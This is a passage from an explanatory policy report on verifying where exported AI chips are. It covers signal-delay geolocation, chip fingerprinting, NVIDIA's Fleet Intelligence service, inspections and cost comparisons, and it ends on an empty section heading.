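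Governments see even less. Exporters file shipment details electronically before goods leave the United States, and BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can read them, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. The filings list quantities and declared end users but not the history of each die. To learn more, investigators usually have to know whom to ask. In the Megaspeed case, they had to request NVIDIA's sales records, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Even the optional registry in the Chip Security Act would cover only the last part of the chain, from the exported chip to its location and user.

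## Theory and experiments on locating a chip by signal delay

Ping-based location verification checks where a chip is now, while company records show where it was when they were last updated. A trusted landmark server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means that the chip is nearby. Internet researchers developed the method to locate remote computers and to check where cloud companies kept their customers' data. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne applied it to AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

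### How the exchange works

The landmark must be able to verify that the reply came from the right chip. NVIDIA's H100 has an on-chip "root of trust", a protected circuit that the chip's other security features depend on. According to NVIDIA, when the chip starts up in confidential-computing mode, which shields code and data from whoever runs the server, it can produce a signed report on its state. The private key used to sign the report stays inside the chip.

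*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a technical review, outlines how a landmark could use such a key:

1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to the landmark.
2. The landmark sends a challenge, such as a random number it has never used before, and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns the signature.
4. The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives, and checks the signature.
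5. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The challenge has to be new each time, or the holder could record one reply, move the chip and play the recording back. The signature prevents another computer near the landmark from answering in the chip's place. The timer runs on the landmark because the holder could tamper with a clock on the chip.

In some designs the chip works out its own location, so the landmark has to prove its identity too. Scott Best of Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that the operator of a private data center can impersonate Google's servers, making a chip seem to be 5 milliseconds from one when it is not. Authenticating the network traffic would expose the impersonation.

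A GPU normally connects to the internet through the server's ordinary processor (CPU), which the holder controls. An implementation plan also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore requires that the CPU pass on signed messages without being able to create them. In Intel's attestation service, for example, a driver on the GPU's server supplies the GPU's evidence, and the service forwards it to NVIDIA for checking. A landmark can check a signature after the timer stops, but the measured time includes signing the message and passing it through the server.

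### Turning time into distance

Light in a glass fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds gives this limit:

distance ≤ 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* km

The speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, gives a limit of 150*t* km. This limit is more cautious than one based on fiber, because a radio or satellite link can be faster than fiber and no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum.

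Real replies take longer than the distance requires. If the chip is *d* km away, and signing, queues and detours add *w* milliseconds, the round trip through fiber is:

*t* = *d* ÷ 100 + *w*

Multiplying by 100 gives 100*t* = *d* + 100*w*. Each wasted millisecond adds 100 km to the limit, or 150 km at the vacuum speed. A verifier who knew how long signing takes could subtract that time, but a holder who found a way to sign faster could then keep the chip farther away than the calculated limit.

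Take a landmark in Singapore, about 2,000 km from the nearest part of mainland China. A reply from China needs at least 20 milliseconds through fiber, or 13.3 at the vacuum speed. The table assumes 5 milliseconds of wasted time for every chip:

| Chip's real location | Round trip | Limit in fiber | Limit in a vacuum | Does the reply exclude mainland China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 20 km away | 5.2 ms | 520 km | 780 km | Yes |
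| Kuala Lumpur, 310 km | 8.1 ms | 810 km | 1,215 km | Yes |
| Bangkok, 1,430 km | 19.3 ms | 1,930 km | 2,895 km | Only if the signal stayed in fiber |
| Guangzhou, 2,630 km | 31.3 ms | 3,130 km | 4,695 km | No |

The Bangkok chip barely passes the fiber test, and one more millisecond of congestion would make it fail. It needs a closer landmark.

### Why a slow reply proves nothing

A chip in Kuala Lumpur on a badly congested network could also take 31.3 milliseconds to reply, so the landmark's measurement would not distinguish it from the one in Guangzhou. The holder can delay a reply, but cannot make it arrive before the signal has had time to travel. As long as the key is secret and the landmark is honest, the vacuum test therefore cannot clear a chip that is in China, though it may fail to clear one that is where it should be.

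Slow replies are common because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that goes through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covers 11,050 km instead of 7,500. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai was about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a round trip above 200 milliseconds, like these two, doesn't rule out any location.

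IAPS also worked through examples of two hypothetical chips, one in Tokyo and one in Shanghai, using a landmark in Osaka and real average times between data centers. The one-way time from Tokyo was 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 km of the landmark and makes China an implausible location. The time from Shanghai was 24.24 milliseconds, which only puts the chip within 4,848 km, so regulators could not rule out China and would have to investigate.

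The Tokyo result depends on the choice of speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit grows to about 1,400 km, and Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka, so this more cautious test would have left a legal chip in Tokyo unresolved. IAPS tried the vacuum speed on real ping times and thought it might fail to clear legitimate chips more than half the time. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem there, which is why the number and placement of landmarks matter so much.

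### Combining several landmarks

Each reply shows that the chip is inside a circle around one landmark, and several replies together show that it is where the circles overlap. Suppose the chip in Kuala Lumpur answers a landmark in Singapore in 6 milliseconds and one in Bangkok in 15. At the speed of signals in fiber, it can be at most 600 km from Singapore and 1,500 km from Bangkok. Palembang, in southern Sumatra, is inside the Singapore circle but about 1,900 km from Bangkok, so the second reply excludes it. A very slow reply to a third landmark would give a circle too large to narrow the location further, but it would not make the estimate worse.

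Most internet geolocation studies also estimate the typical distance that corresponds to each delay. In the method that Sheng and colleagues published in 2024, landmarks at known distances from one another first exchange pings. The method plots distance against delay and draws a curve that lies above about 95% of the measurements. The landmarks then ping the target, typically 20 times, and use the fastest reply, which is the one least delayed by congestion.

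The experimental results look much better than the strict limits. *Location Verification for AI Chips* reports that Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz reached an accuracy of about 100 km in Europe in 2022, using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 machines. It also reports that Sheng and colleagues reached similar accuracy in the United States with 450 landmarks. IAPS cites a 2023 study with a median error below 10 km where landmarks were dense and well placed.

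These accuracy figures are for ordinary computers on the internet, and they rely on calibrated curves, which assume that the target's connection resembles the ones used to draw them. A machine on a private line with fewer detours can therefore seem closer than it is, and added delay can move the estimated location instead of just widening the circle of possible locations. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which added delay shifted the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping notice. The strict limits do not have this weakness. They are probably the better choice for export controls wherever landmarks are close enough, because whether a chip is outside China usually matters more than its exact address.

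Near a border, the time available is short. Taipei is about 170 km from the coast of Fujian, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.7 milliseconds to exclude mainland China at the fiber speed, or 1.1 milliseconds at the vacuum speed. If signing alone took 2 milliseconds, even a chip in the same building as the landmark would fail the test.

### Trials on AI chips

Developers have demonstrated what Avellar and Grunewald call a "rudimentary version" of the signed exchange on NVIDIA H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the landmarks were servers on Google Cloud Run, which anyone can rent. The exchange can therefore run on existing chips and ordinary rented servers. Neither account gives an error distance or the number of chips. TechInformed reported that NVIDIA has since built optional software that times communication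 with NVIDIA's servers.

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page, gives the method's precision as about 50 miles (80 km). If that were a strict limit, the whole exchange, including the signing, would have to finish within 0.8 milliseconds. The figure is more plausible as a calibrated estimate, or for a data center with a landmark nearby.

The most detailed public numbers come from a June 2026 trial on rented GPUs. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) checked cloud companies' claims as a customer could, without the companies' help. They compared each provider's stated location with network delays and tested whether the delays could rule out a list of decoy cities around the world.

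| Run | Landmarks with usable times | Tightest single limit | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU said to be in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Excluded nine, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Excluded all 11 |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | Excluded all 11 |

In the Sofia run, the researchers measured delays to a fixed set of well-known measuring points. For the V100 and the B200, they used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, which contacted each GPU's server. One device got an answer from the B200's server in 0.79 milliseconds, which by the formula above puts the server within 79 km. Combining the circles placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center and the V100 within 270 km. The V100 result was less precise because its nearest reliable landmark was farther away.

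The experiment shows how much a nearby landmark helps, but it tested only part of the protocol. The devices timed ordinary network replies from the server, which the GPU did not sign. A quick reply therefore located the server's network connection, and the researchers needed separate measurements to link that connection to a particular GPU. They also had no independent record of where the GPUs were, so they compared the timings with the providers' claims. The agreement makes those claims more credible but does not measure the method's error exactly.

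The decoys were also fairly easy to exclude because they were spread around the world. Excluding Singapore for a server in Europe is much easier than excluding Shenzhen for a server in Hanoi.

### Recognizing a chip without its key

Scher and Thiergart call protecting the private key the main security issue in the signed exchange, because someone who extracted the key could answer from a different place. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that NVIDIA's key is on the chip and that extracting it would take highly specialized tools. But Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that NVIDIA did not design confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks.

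At a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Tee and Happel proposed instead identifying a GPU by its physical behavior. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike. Their program has the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. This order differs from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed sets which threads take part and how long each one waits, so each seed produces a different fingerprint from the same chip. Before a chip is sold, the verifier would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. Later, it would send one of those seeds as the challenge and compare the resulting fingerprint with the record.

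The experiment used 24 H200s rented through the cloud marketplace vast.ai. Each GPU ran the program ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. Eight of every ten runs served as the record and the other two as later checks. The program matched a single check to the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When it used the better match from a pair of checks, it was right every time. The paper's abstract reports this result as "up to 100%", and its 95% confidence interval goes down to 98.5%.

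Choosing correctly among 24 chips is much easier than choosing among hundreds of thousands. Even if accuracy did not fall with scale, an error rate of 1.5% would produce 1,500 mistakes in one round of checks on 100,000 chips. Tee and Happel expect that identifying chips in larger groups would require more fingerprints per chip. They have not shown that a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts, temperature changes and years of use, or that nobody could imitate one with a simulation.

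The record would take some work to create. With eight runs of 2.9 seconds for each seed, enough seeds for weekly checks over five years would take:

260 seeds × 8 runs × 2.9 seconds ≈ 100 minutes per chip

Fingerprinting is harder to use for timing, because the landmark's timer would include the 2.9 seconds that the program takes to run. A holder who could make it run 1% faster, for example by raising the chip's clock speed, would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km in fiber. This is more than the distance from Singapore to Guangzhou. A separate signed ping would restore the precision but would again depend on the key. For now, fingerprinting looks more useful for checking a chip's identity than for measuring its distance.

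Alpay and Alpay use a different fingerprint, based on how long each processing unit takes to read from different parts of memory. It barely changed during six hours at full load on one RTX 5090, and it distinguished that chip from an RTX PRO 6000 without error. These are different products, so the result does not show that the method can tell two H100s apart. The memory timings did reveal the type of chip. A B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon, and reads across the join took about 30 clock cycles longer. The older V100 showed no such division. A test like this could catch a holder who substituted a cheaper model for the one on the invoice.

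### Satellites, network maps and neighboring machines

Phones find their location much more precisely than any ping could, but their methods are hard to rely on for chips because a chip's owner, unlike most phone owners, may want the reported location to be wrong.

| Method | Typical precision | Main problem for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 3–100 m | Data-center walls can block the signal, and false signals are cheap to produce |
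| Maps of cell towers and Wi-Fi networks | 50–500 m in cities | The chip needs an antenna, and holders can manipulate the inputs |
| Ping timing | 10–1,000 km | Precision depends on nearby landmarks |
| Checks between neighboring machines | None | The machines can all move together |

Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and researchers have built equipment to imitate them for about $200. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course, and the ship's instruments did not detect the change. Europe's Galileo satellites now offer authenticated signals, which *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests using to supplement delay measurements at data centers near borders. The owner would have to install an antenna outside the server room. IAPS warns that even protected satellite signals might be vulnerable to replay, so delay measurements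 would still be needed.

Internet addresses are easier to check than satellite signals because every networked server has an address. But *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, a draft internet standard since replaced by a newer draft, explains that these addresses describe how traffic reaches the server, which VPNs or proxies can easily disguise. Public databases of addresses and routes can still help catch careless chip holders and check a suspicious ping result.

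Mark Tehranipoor, a co-founder of the security company Caspia Technologies, described to Semiconductor Engineering a system in which machines regularly ping their neighbors. If someone takes one server away, the others stop getting its replies. The system needs no outside landmarks and reveals very little to outsiders, but it shows only that the machines are together, so it would not detect someone moving the whole group. Large orders like those in the Super Micro case could therefore have passed neighbor checks if the servers moved and started up together.

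Neighbors can be used to locate a chip if at least one of them has a known position. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that specially protected chips could act as landmarks for each other. A chip could also measure its own distance from a landmark without giving its identity, then issue a signed statement that it is in an allowed area. The verifier would learn whether the chip complied but not which city it was in. This requires more trust in the chip, which would do the measuring as well as the signing.

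### Weaknesses and proposed remedies

Key theft would do the most damage, because a correct signature would no longer show which chip had answered. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress argues in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that stealing keys at scale would be hard, because each GPU has its own key and a smuggler might have to extract thousands. That would deter many smugglers but perhaps not a government. The proposed remedies are stronger physical protection around the key and chip fingerprints as a second proof of identity. A chip registry would also help, because a false reply would have to match the chip's declared location, not just appear to come from outside China.

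A compromised landmark can report a false time even if the chip and its key are untouched. IAPS cites a 2021 study in which manipulating a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. One bad landmark is especially harmful when the verifier just overlaps circles, because a circle that is too small can exclude the chip's real location. This happened by accident in the B200 trial, when one of the 169 devices that responded reported a time that was impossibly short for its distant registered address, probably because the address was wrong. The researchers looked for the location that fitted the most devices and discarded the outlier. The same approach helps against deliberately false times as long as most landmarks are accurate. Operators can also harden the servers and keep them out of countries that have a reason to interfere.

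Verifiers can handle deliberate delay by setting a maximum reply time and treating any chip that exceeds it as unconfirmed, whatever the reason. This only works if legally used chips usually reply in time, so it requires landmarks close to where companies use them. AI Frontiers notes that an unusually wide range of possible locations can itself be a warning sign.

A chip cannot respond without power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method therefore reveals very little while chips are in shipping or storage, which is when much of the alleged diversion took place. However, a chip that disappears in transit would eventually fail to report from its destination. CNAS proposes that buyers verify a chip's location within a month of shipment and at regular intervals afterward, and that the chip designer investigate and tell BIS when a notable batch goes missing.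 These checks would give investigators a date, a batch and a buyer much sooner than a tip or a customs discrepancy would, though they would not prevent the diversion.

Owners also have innocent reasons to take chips offline, such as repairs, resale and scrapping. They would have to report these events, and somebody would have to check the reports. Some data centers are deliberately kept off the outside internet, and trade groups have cited them in objecting to location checks. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act would let those sites use audits or inventories instead. This is reasonable for a secure laboratory, but it brings back the problem of staged inspections.

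### What the small trials leave unknown

No published trial has checked thousands of AI chips at known sites, so there is no reliable false-alarm rate. If a verifier checked 100,000 chips every week and 0.1% of those at their declared locations responded too slowly, it would get about 100 false alerts a week. *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends repeating the measurement over hours or days and flagging only a consistent pattern. Repetition works well against brief network congestion, but helps much less when a data center's internet provider always sends traffic by an indirect route, because that site will fail every time.

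The number of landmarks needed is also uncertain. IAPS thought several dozen would be enough to show that chips were outside restricted countries, while AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that good accuracy worldwide would take fewer than 500. The European geolocation study used 80 landmarks and the American one used 450, each for a single region. Some of this difference comes from different aims, since showing from a distance that a chip is not in China takes fewer landmarks than finding its city. But the best results come from Europe and the United States, and most of the alleged smuggling routes pass through Southeast Asia, where the networks are different.

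Researchers also need to measure how long a GPU on a busy server takes to receive, sign and return a challenge. A few milliseconds could make the test useless in Taipei, though they would hardly matter in Kuala Lumpur. The B200's time of 0.79 milliseconds does not answer this question, because it came from the server's network connection.

None of the GPU trials included a capable opponent either. Alpay and Alpay's decoys were addresses on a list, and nobody moved a chip to one and tried to hide it. Tee and Happel say their fingerprint would need repeated rounds of testing by people trying to defeat it.

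Trade groups want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. A regional pilot would avoid most of the dispute. A few thousand chips in Singapore and Malaysia, at sites inspectors had already visited, would be enough to measure reply times and false alarms. A separate team could try to fool the system.

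## Location checks in use and simulations of what they cost

NVIDIA already runs a location service on far more chips than a regional pilot would need. The service began as a maintenance tool, and NVIDIA now wants some foreign customers to use it to prove that their chips are where they should be. BIS still relies mostly on tips, records and visits.

### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor how their chips perform across data centers. The software could also reveal what country the chips are in. NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). NVIDIA made the software generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge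 Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA advertised the tool for viewing all of a company's GPUs in one place, monitoring their health, and verifying their integrity with cryptography. An honest operator has reasons to want all three, because it earns no rent from a broken processor.

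EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that a small program on the customer's servers collects data on the GPUs' health, integrity and inventory, which Fleet Intelligence combines with communication delays and other measurements to estimate location. According to Avellar and Grunewald, NVIDIA measures the delays to servers that it runs itself. The service therefore uses the ping method, with NVIDIA as the landmark operator. Avellar and Grunewald also report that the feature was due to appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200.

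The owner controls the server the program runs on, so the program's inventory is good evidence only if the owner is honest. A signed reply that arrives quickly is much harder to fake. NVIDIA also offers the software as open source, so outsiders can at least read the code and see what it collects.

Customers see the data on their own GPUs. NVIDIA presumably sees it too, because it runs Fleet Intelligence as a managed service. EconoTimes says the aim is to let both NVIDIA and regulators check that chips are at authorized sites. NVIDIA says customers can use the service to verify their products' identity and location for BIS audits, which suggests that BIS gets records from customers on request rather than monitoring chip locations live.

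On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. By then the service covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist, and fewer than the 136,000 processors that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported.

Neoclouds are a sensible group to start with because the largest unresolved allegation concerns one. But the requirement would not have applied to the fake real-estate company in Tampa, which was neither foreign nor a cloud provider. NVIDIA's power over neoclouds comes mainly from its ability to refuse them chips, which reportedly did not stop Megaspeed.

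*Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg described the program as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls. Some of NVIDIA's partners may cooperate for commercial reasons. Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would install the software if promising to do so helped those customers get approved. He also worried that the new American rules were "vilifying an entire region."

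### Trackers, tips and BIS visits

In August 2025, Reuters reported that American authorities had also secretly put location trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they thought were at high risk of diversion to China, citing two people with direct knowledge of the tactic. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which quotes the Reuters report, names Dell, Super Micro, NVIDIA and AMD among the manufacturers.

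A tracker works during shipping and storage, when a chip cannot answer a ping. However, it locates the box or server it travels in, not the chip itself, and investigators need a reason to pick that shipment beforehand. Because they pick suspicious shipments, their results cannot show how common diversion is among ordinary ones.

BIS finds most of its suspects by means other than location checks. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the agency uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and checks on end users abroad. He sees the aim as detecting and breaking up large smuggling rings, since nobody could stop every smuggler.

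Transformer calls BIS's resources "extremely constrained." The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that even this would not fully make up the shortfall, and that BIS's technology is outdated. Many of their proposals therefore assign the work to exporters or to private auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet.

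Even without a list of serial numbers, inspectors can tell that chips are probably somewhere else if a company has bought far more than its building could hold. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relied heavily on facility inspections in the 1980s and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Inspectors who visit only the data centers named in a license could similarly miss an undeclared one.

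### Checks by document, visit, video and mail

Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways of checking a chip's location, all of which they think BIS, companies or auditors could put in place within about a year:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documentation checks | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
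| Remote video inspections | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Auditor-directed video walkthroughs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Ping-based location verification | Novel | High | Not invasive |

These ratings are the judgments of two researchers. Nobody has run the six methods side by side on the same chips.

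In a documentation check, an auditor checks whether the parties, quantities and destination on the export license match those on the purchase order, invoice and end-user statement. The auditor then compares these documents with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving reports. Language models could do much of the reading. Avellar and Grunewald would use such checks mainly to confirm that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers. They expect the checks to work only against people of low or moderate sophistication.

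Before a site visit, the company sends inspectors its inventory, a map of its racks and its shipping logs. The inspectors check the racks for a random sample of serial numbers and photograph what they find. Because labels can be false, the inspectors could use them as a first screen and then do a slower check, confirming a running chip's identity with its built-in key.

Fixed cameras cost less than repeated visits. The IAEA monitors nuclear material with cameras housed in tamper-indicating containers, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. In a data center, each camera would need a cryptographic identity and a second camera watching it. The main worry is that the operator could replace the live picture with AI-generated video. In a walkthrough, an employee carries the camera instead, and the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such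 as to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

Random return requests would go through American embassies, consulates or commercial offices and give owners a day or two to send in a chip. Meeting that short deadline would show that the chip was already in the country. BIS could lend the owner a replacement while it examined the chip, but it would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a replica or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore start in a few places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

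Random requests work well when many chips are missing. If a fraction *f* of a large fleet is gone and BIS requests *k* chips, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

With 10% of the chips missing, 20 requests have an 88% chance of exposing the owner. With 1% missing, the chance falls to 18%, and BIS would need about 300 requests to reach 95%, which is a lot of hardware for an embassy to store. The same formula applies to an inspector who samples serial numbers in the racks, and checking 300 chips that way is much easier than mailing them.

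### CSET's comparison

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Feldgoise works, published a broader comparison in September 2026. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, covers five categories of method:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, estimates from the networks a chip connects to, and pings

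The study required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods all failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

CSET rejects mail-in chip inspections as insecure, while Avellar and Grunewald rate random requests to mail chips in as highly effective. They may disagree partly because they apply different standards. Avellar and Grunewald count a method as useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined owner could still defeat it.

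Fleet Intelligence does not fit neatly into CSET's categories. It would fail on security as an inventory tool, but its delay measurements could count as pings if the chips sign their replies. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. NVIDIA runs its own servers, and a company that earns money from a neocloud has a reason not to investigate slow replies closely.

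If the government requires location checks, CSET proposes letting each company choose at first among the methods that meet the government's criteria. After a test period, BIS could impose one method or keep the choice open. CSET also proposes making a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands several times. This could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. The rule would help track chips that are resold without the first seller's knowledge.

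The CSET team compared the two methods that passed, inspections and pings, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. For each scenario, the team modeled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Pings detected at least as many chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

Each of the ten million scenarios is a combination of inputs that the researchers chose, and running more combinations does not make those inputs more accurate. The least certain input is probably the share of diverted chips that pings would catch, because no published trial has measured it against a capable smuggler. It is therefore worth working out when pings could lose.

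### What pings and visits cost per chip

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network of landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million for developing the firmware. If one network could serve every chip, the cost of the servers per chip would fall as the number of chips grew:

| Chips covered | Lowest annual cost per chip | Highest annual cost per chip |
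|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $25.00 | $125.00 |
| 1 million | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| 5 million | $0.50 | $2.50 |

For a million chips, the firmware and five years of the most expensive network would cost at most $63.50 per chip. The hardware that Megaspeed reportedly imported was worth about $34,000 per processor, so the checks would add less than 0.2% to that price. The network would cost less than 3% of the budget requested for BIS.

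Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2024 IAPS study for these figures, but IAPS's summary of the study gives a lower cost of under $1 million to set up and maintain a system for several years. The servers are cheap by either estimate, and the difference probably comes from how many of them each one assumes.

The staff who follow up alerts could cost about as much. If 0.1% of a million chips wrongly failed the check every week, there would be 52,000 false alerts a year. At two hours per alert and $100 an hour, reviewing them would cost $10.4 million, or another $10.40 per chip.

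Now suppose that a site visit costs $50,000 and finds every missing chip, while pings catch only half of them. If inspectors choose sites at random, the share of chips that smugglers have diverted affects both methods equally and cancels out. What remains is the annual cost per chip covered, divided by the chance of catching a missing chip:

| Method | Adjusted cost per chip |
|---|---|
| Pings, servers only | $5–25 |
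| Pings, with review of false alerts | $26–46 |
| One visit to a site with 500 chips | $100 |
| One visit to a site with 2,000 chips | $25 |
| One visit to a site with 10,000 chips | $5 |

All these inputs except the cost of the servers are made up for illustration, but they show that inspecting a very large data center can be cheaper per chip than using pings. CSET found no scenario in which inspections were the better option, so it presumably assumed that inspections were more expensive or less reliable than in this example, or that pings were better.

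Pings have advantages over inspections. Inspectors could not examine 10,000 chips in a day, and a sample would miss small losses. A visit also covers only one day, while pings can repeat every week. Four visits a year to the largest site would cost $20 per chip instead of $5. CSET adds that pings scale better in the long term as companies deploy more chips, which is consistent with the falling server cost per chip.

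However, good information makes inspections more effective. If a tip makes one site ten times as likely to have lost chips, a visit there finds ten times as many missing chips for the same money. CSET's finding is therefore more convincing for routine checks on a whole fleet than for visits that follow a strong lead. CSET itself recommends using pings broadly and sending inspectors to investigate the leads.

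Both methods have value beyond the detected chips that the simulation counted. Location checks would also force smugglers to spend money on evading them, though Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling this would deter. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial" and thinks the technology's shortcomings have received too little attention.

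### The dispute over feasibility, security and trust

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's staff privately responded to such safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). He added that they "never put anything in writing." NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

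Foster is recalling unrecorded conversations and wants the bill to pass, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But less than three weeks after the interview appeared, NVIDIA announced that it would require a whole class of customers to use location software "to help combat" smuggling. The company would now find it hard to argue that such a system can't be built. The association's claim that it is "untested" is easier to defend, at least for cases where owners try to deceive the system.

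A May 2025 Tech Policy Press article, *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that a chip's location means little without context, because a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is correct for remote access, but a location check could still catch a chip that had moved from Singapore to Shenzhen. The article also says that real-time tracking would require "vast infrastructure." The cost estimates for landmark servers suggest otherwise, and a weekly check would be enough for most purposes.

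NVIDIA publicly objects on security grounds, saying it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms." But the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." It does not stop a company from adding one, and it does not cover spyware that leaks data without hindering the chip.

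A ping needs very little access, and the signed reply reveals nothing about the owner's models or data. But new code on a chip can contain mistakes, which could be serious if the code handles a secret key. Independent review would reduce that risk.

Foreign buyers may distrust the checks even if they are secure. CSIS asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology, and whether they can replace institutional enforcement. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that without location checks BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which drives buyers toward Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. On this view, the checks would let American companies sell more.

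Rudometkin's willingness to install Fleet Intelligence in return for approvals supports this argument a little, though he is one seller with a clear interest. BIS has not promised approvals in return for installing it. The exemption from its November license requirements depends on a company's headquarters or parent, not on whether the company can prove where its chips are.

China's government has also objected. According to Vietnam Star, Chinese officials warned NVIDIA against putting tracking features or "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities" in its chips. Beijing would have reason to dislike any effective check on smuggling into China, so the warning is weak evidence of a technical flaw. It could still affect sales, because NVIDIA can now apply to sell H200s to Chinese companies, which may not want hardware that their government has publicly questioned.

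### What Fleet Intelligence has not yet shown

Until the end of November, Fleet Intelligence ran only on GPUs whose owners had chosen to install it. A smuggler would not have done so, so even a perfect record among these chips would be very weak evidence of how well the service detects diversion.

The same GPUs would also be good for measuring false alarms, because most of their owners are probably honest. NVIDIA announced how many GPUs were covered, but it gave no error rate or count of chips found in the wrong place. It could publish how long the chips take to reply, how often a correctly placed chip appears to be in the wrong place, and how results in Southeast Asia compare with those in Europe and the United States.

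The compulsory phase should produce better evidence, some of which would not depend on timing. NVIDIA knows how many GPUs it sold directly to each neocloud, and it will be able to see how many of them appear in Fleet Intelligence. If a neocloud bought 10,000 GPUs and enrolled 6,000, NVIDIA would see the gap without an on-site count, and the neocloud would have to account for the other 4,000. Storage, repairs and resale would explain part of any gap, and purchases through resellers would complicate the count.

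## Audits of software inventories and training-data records

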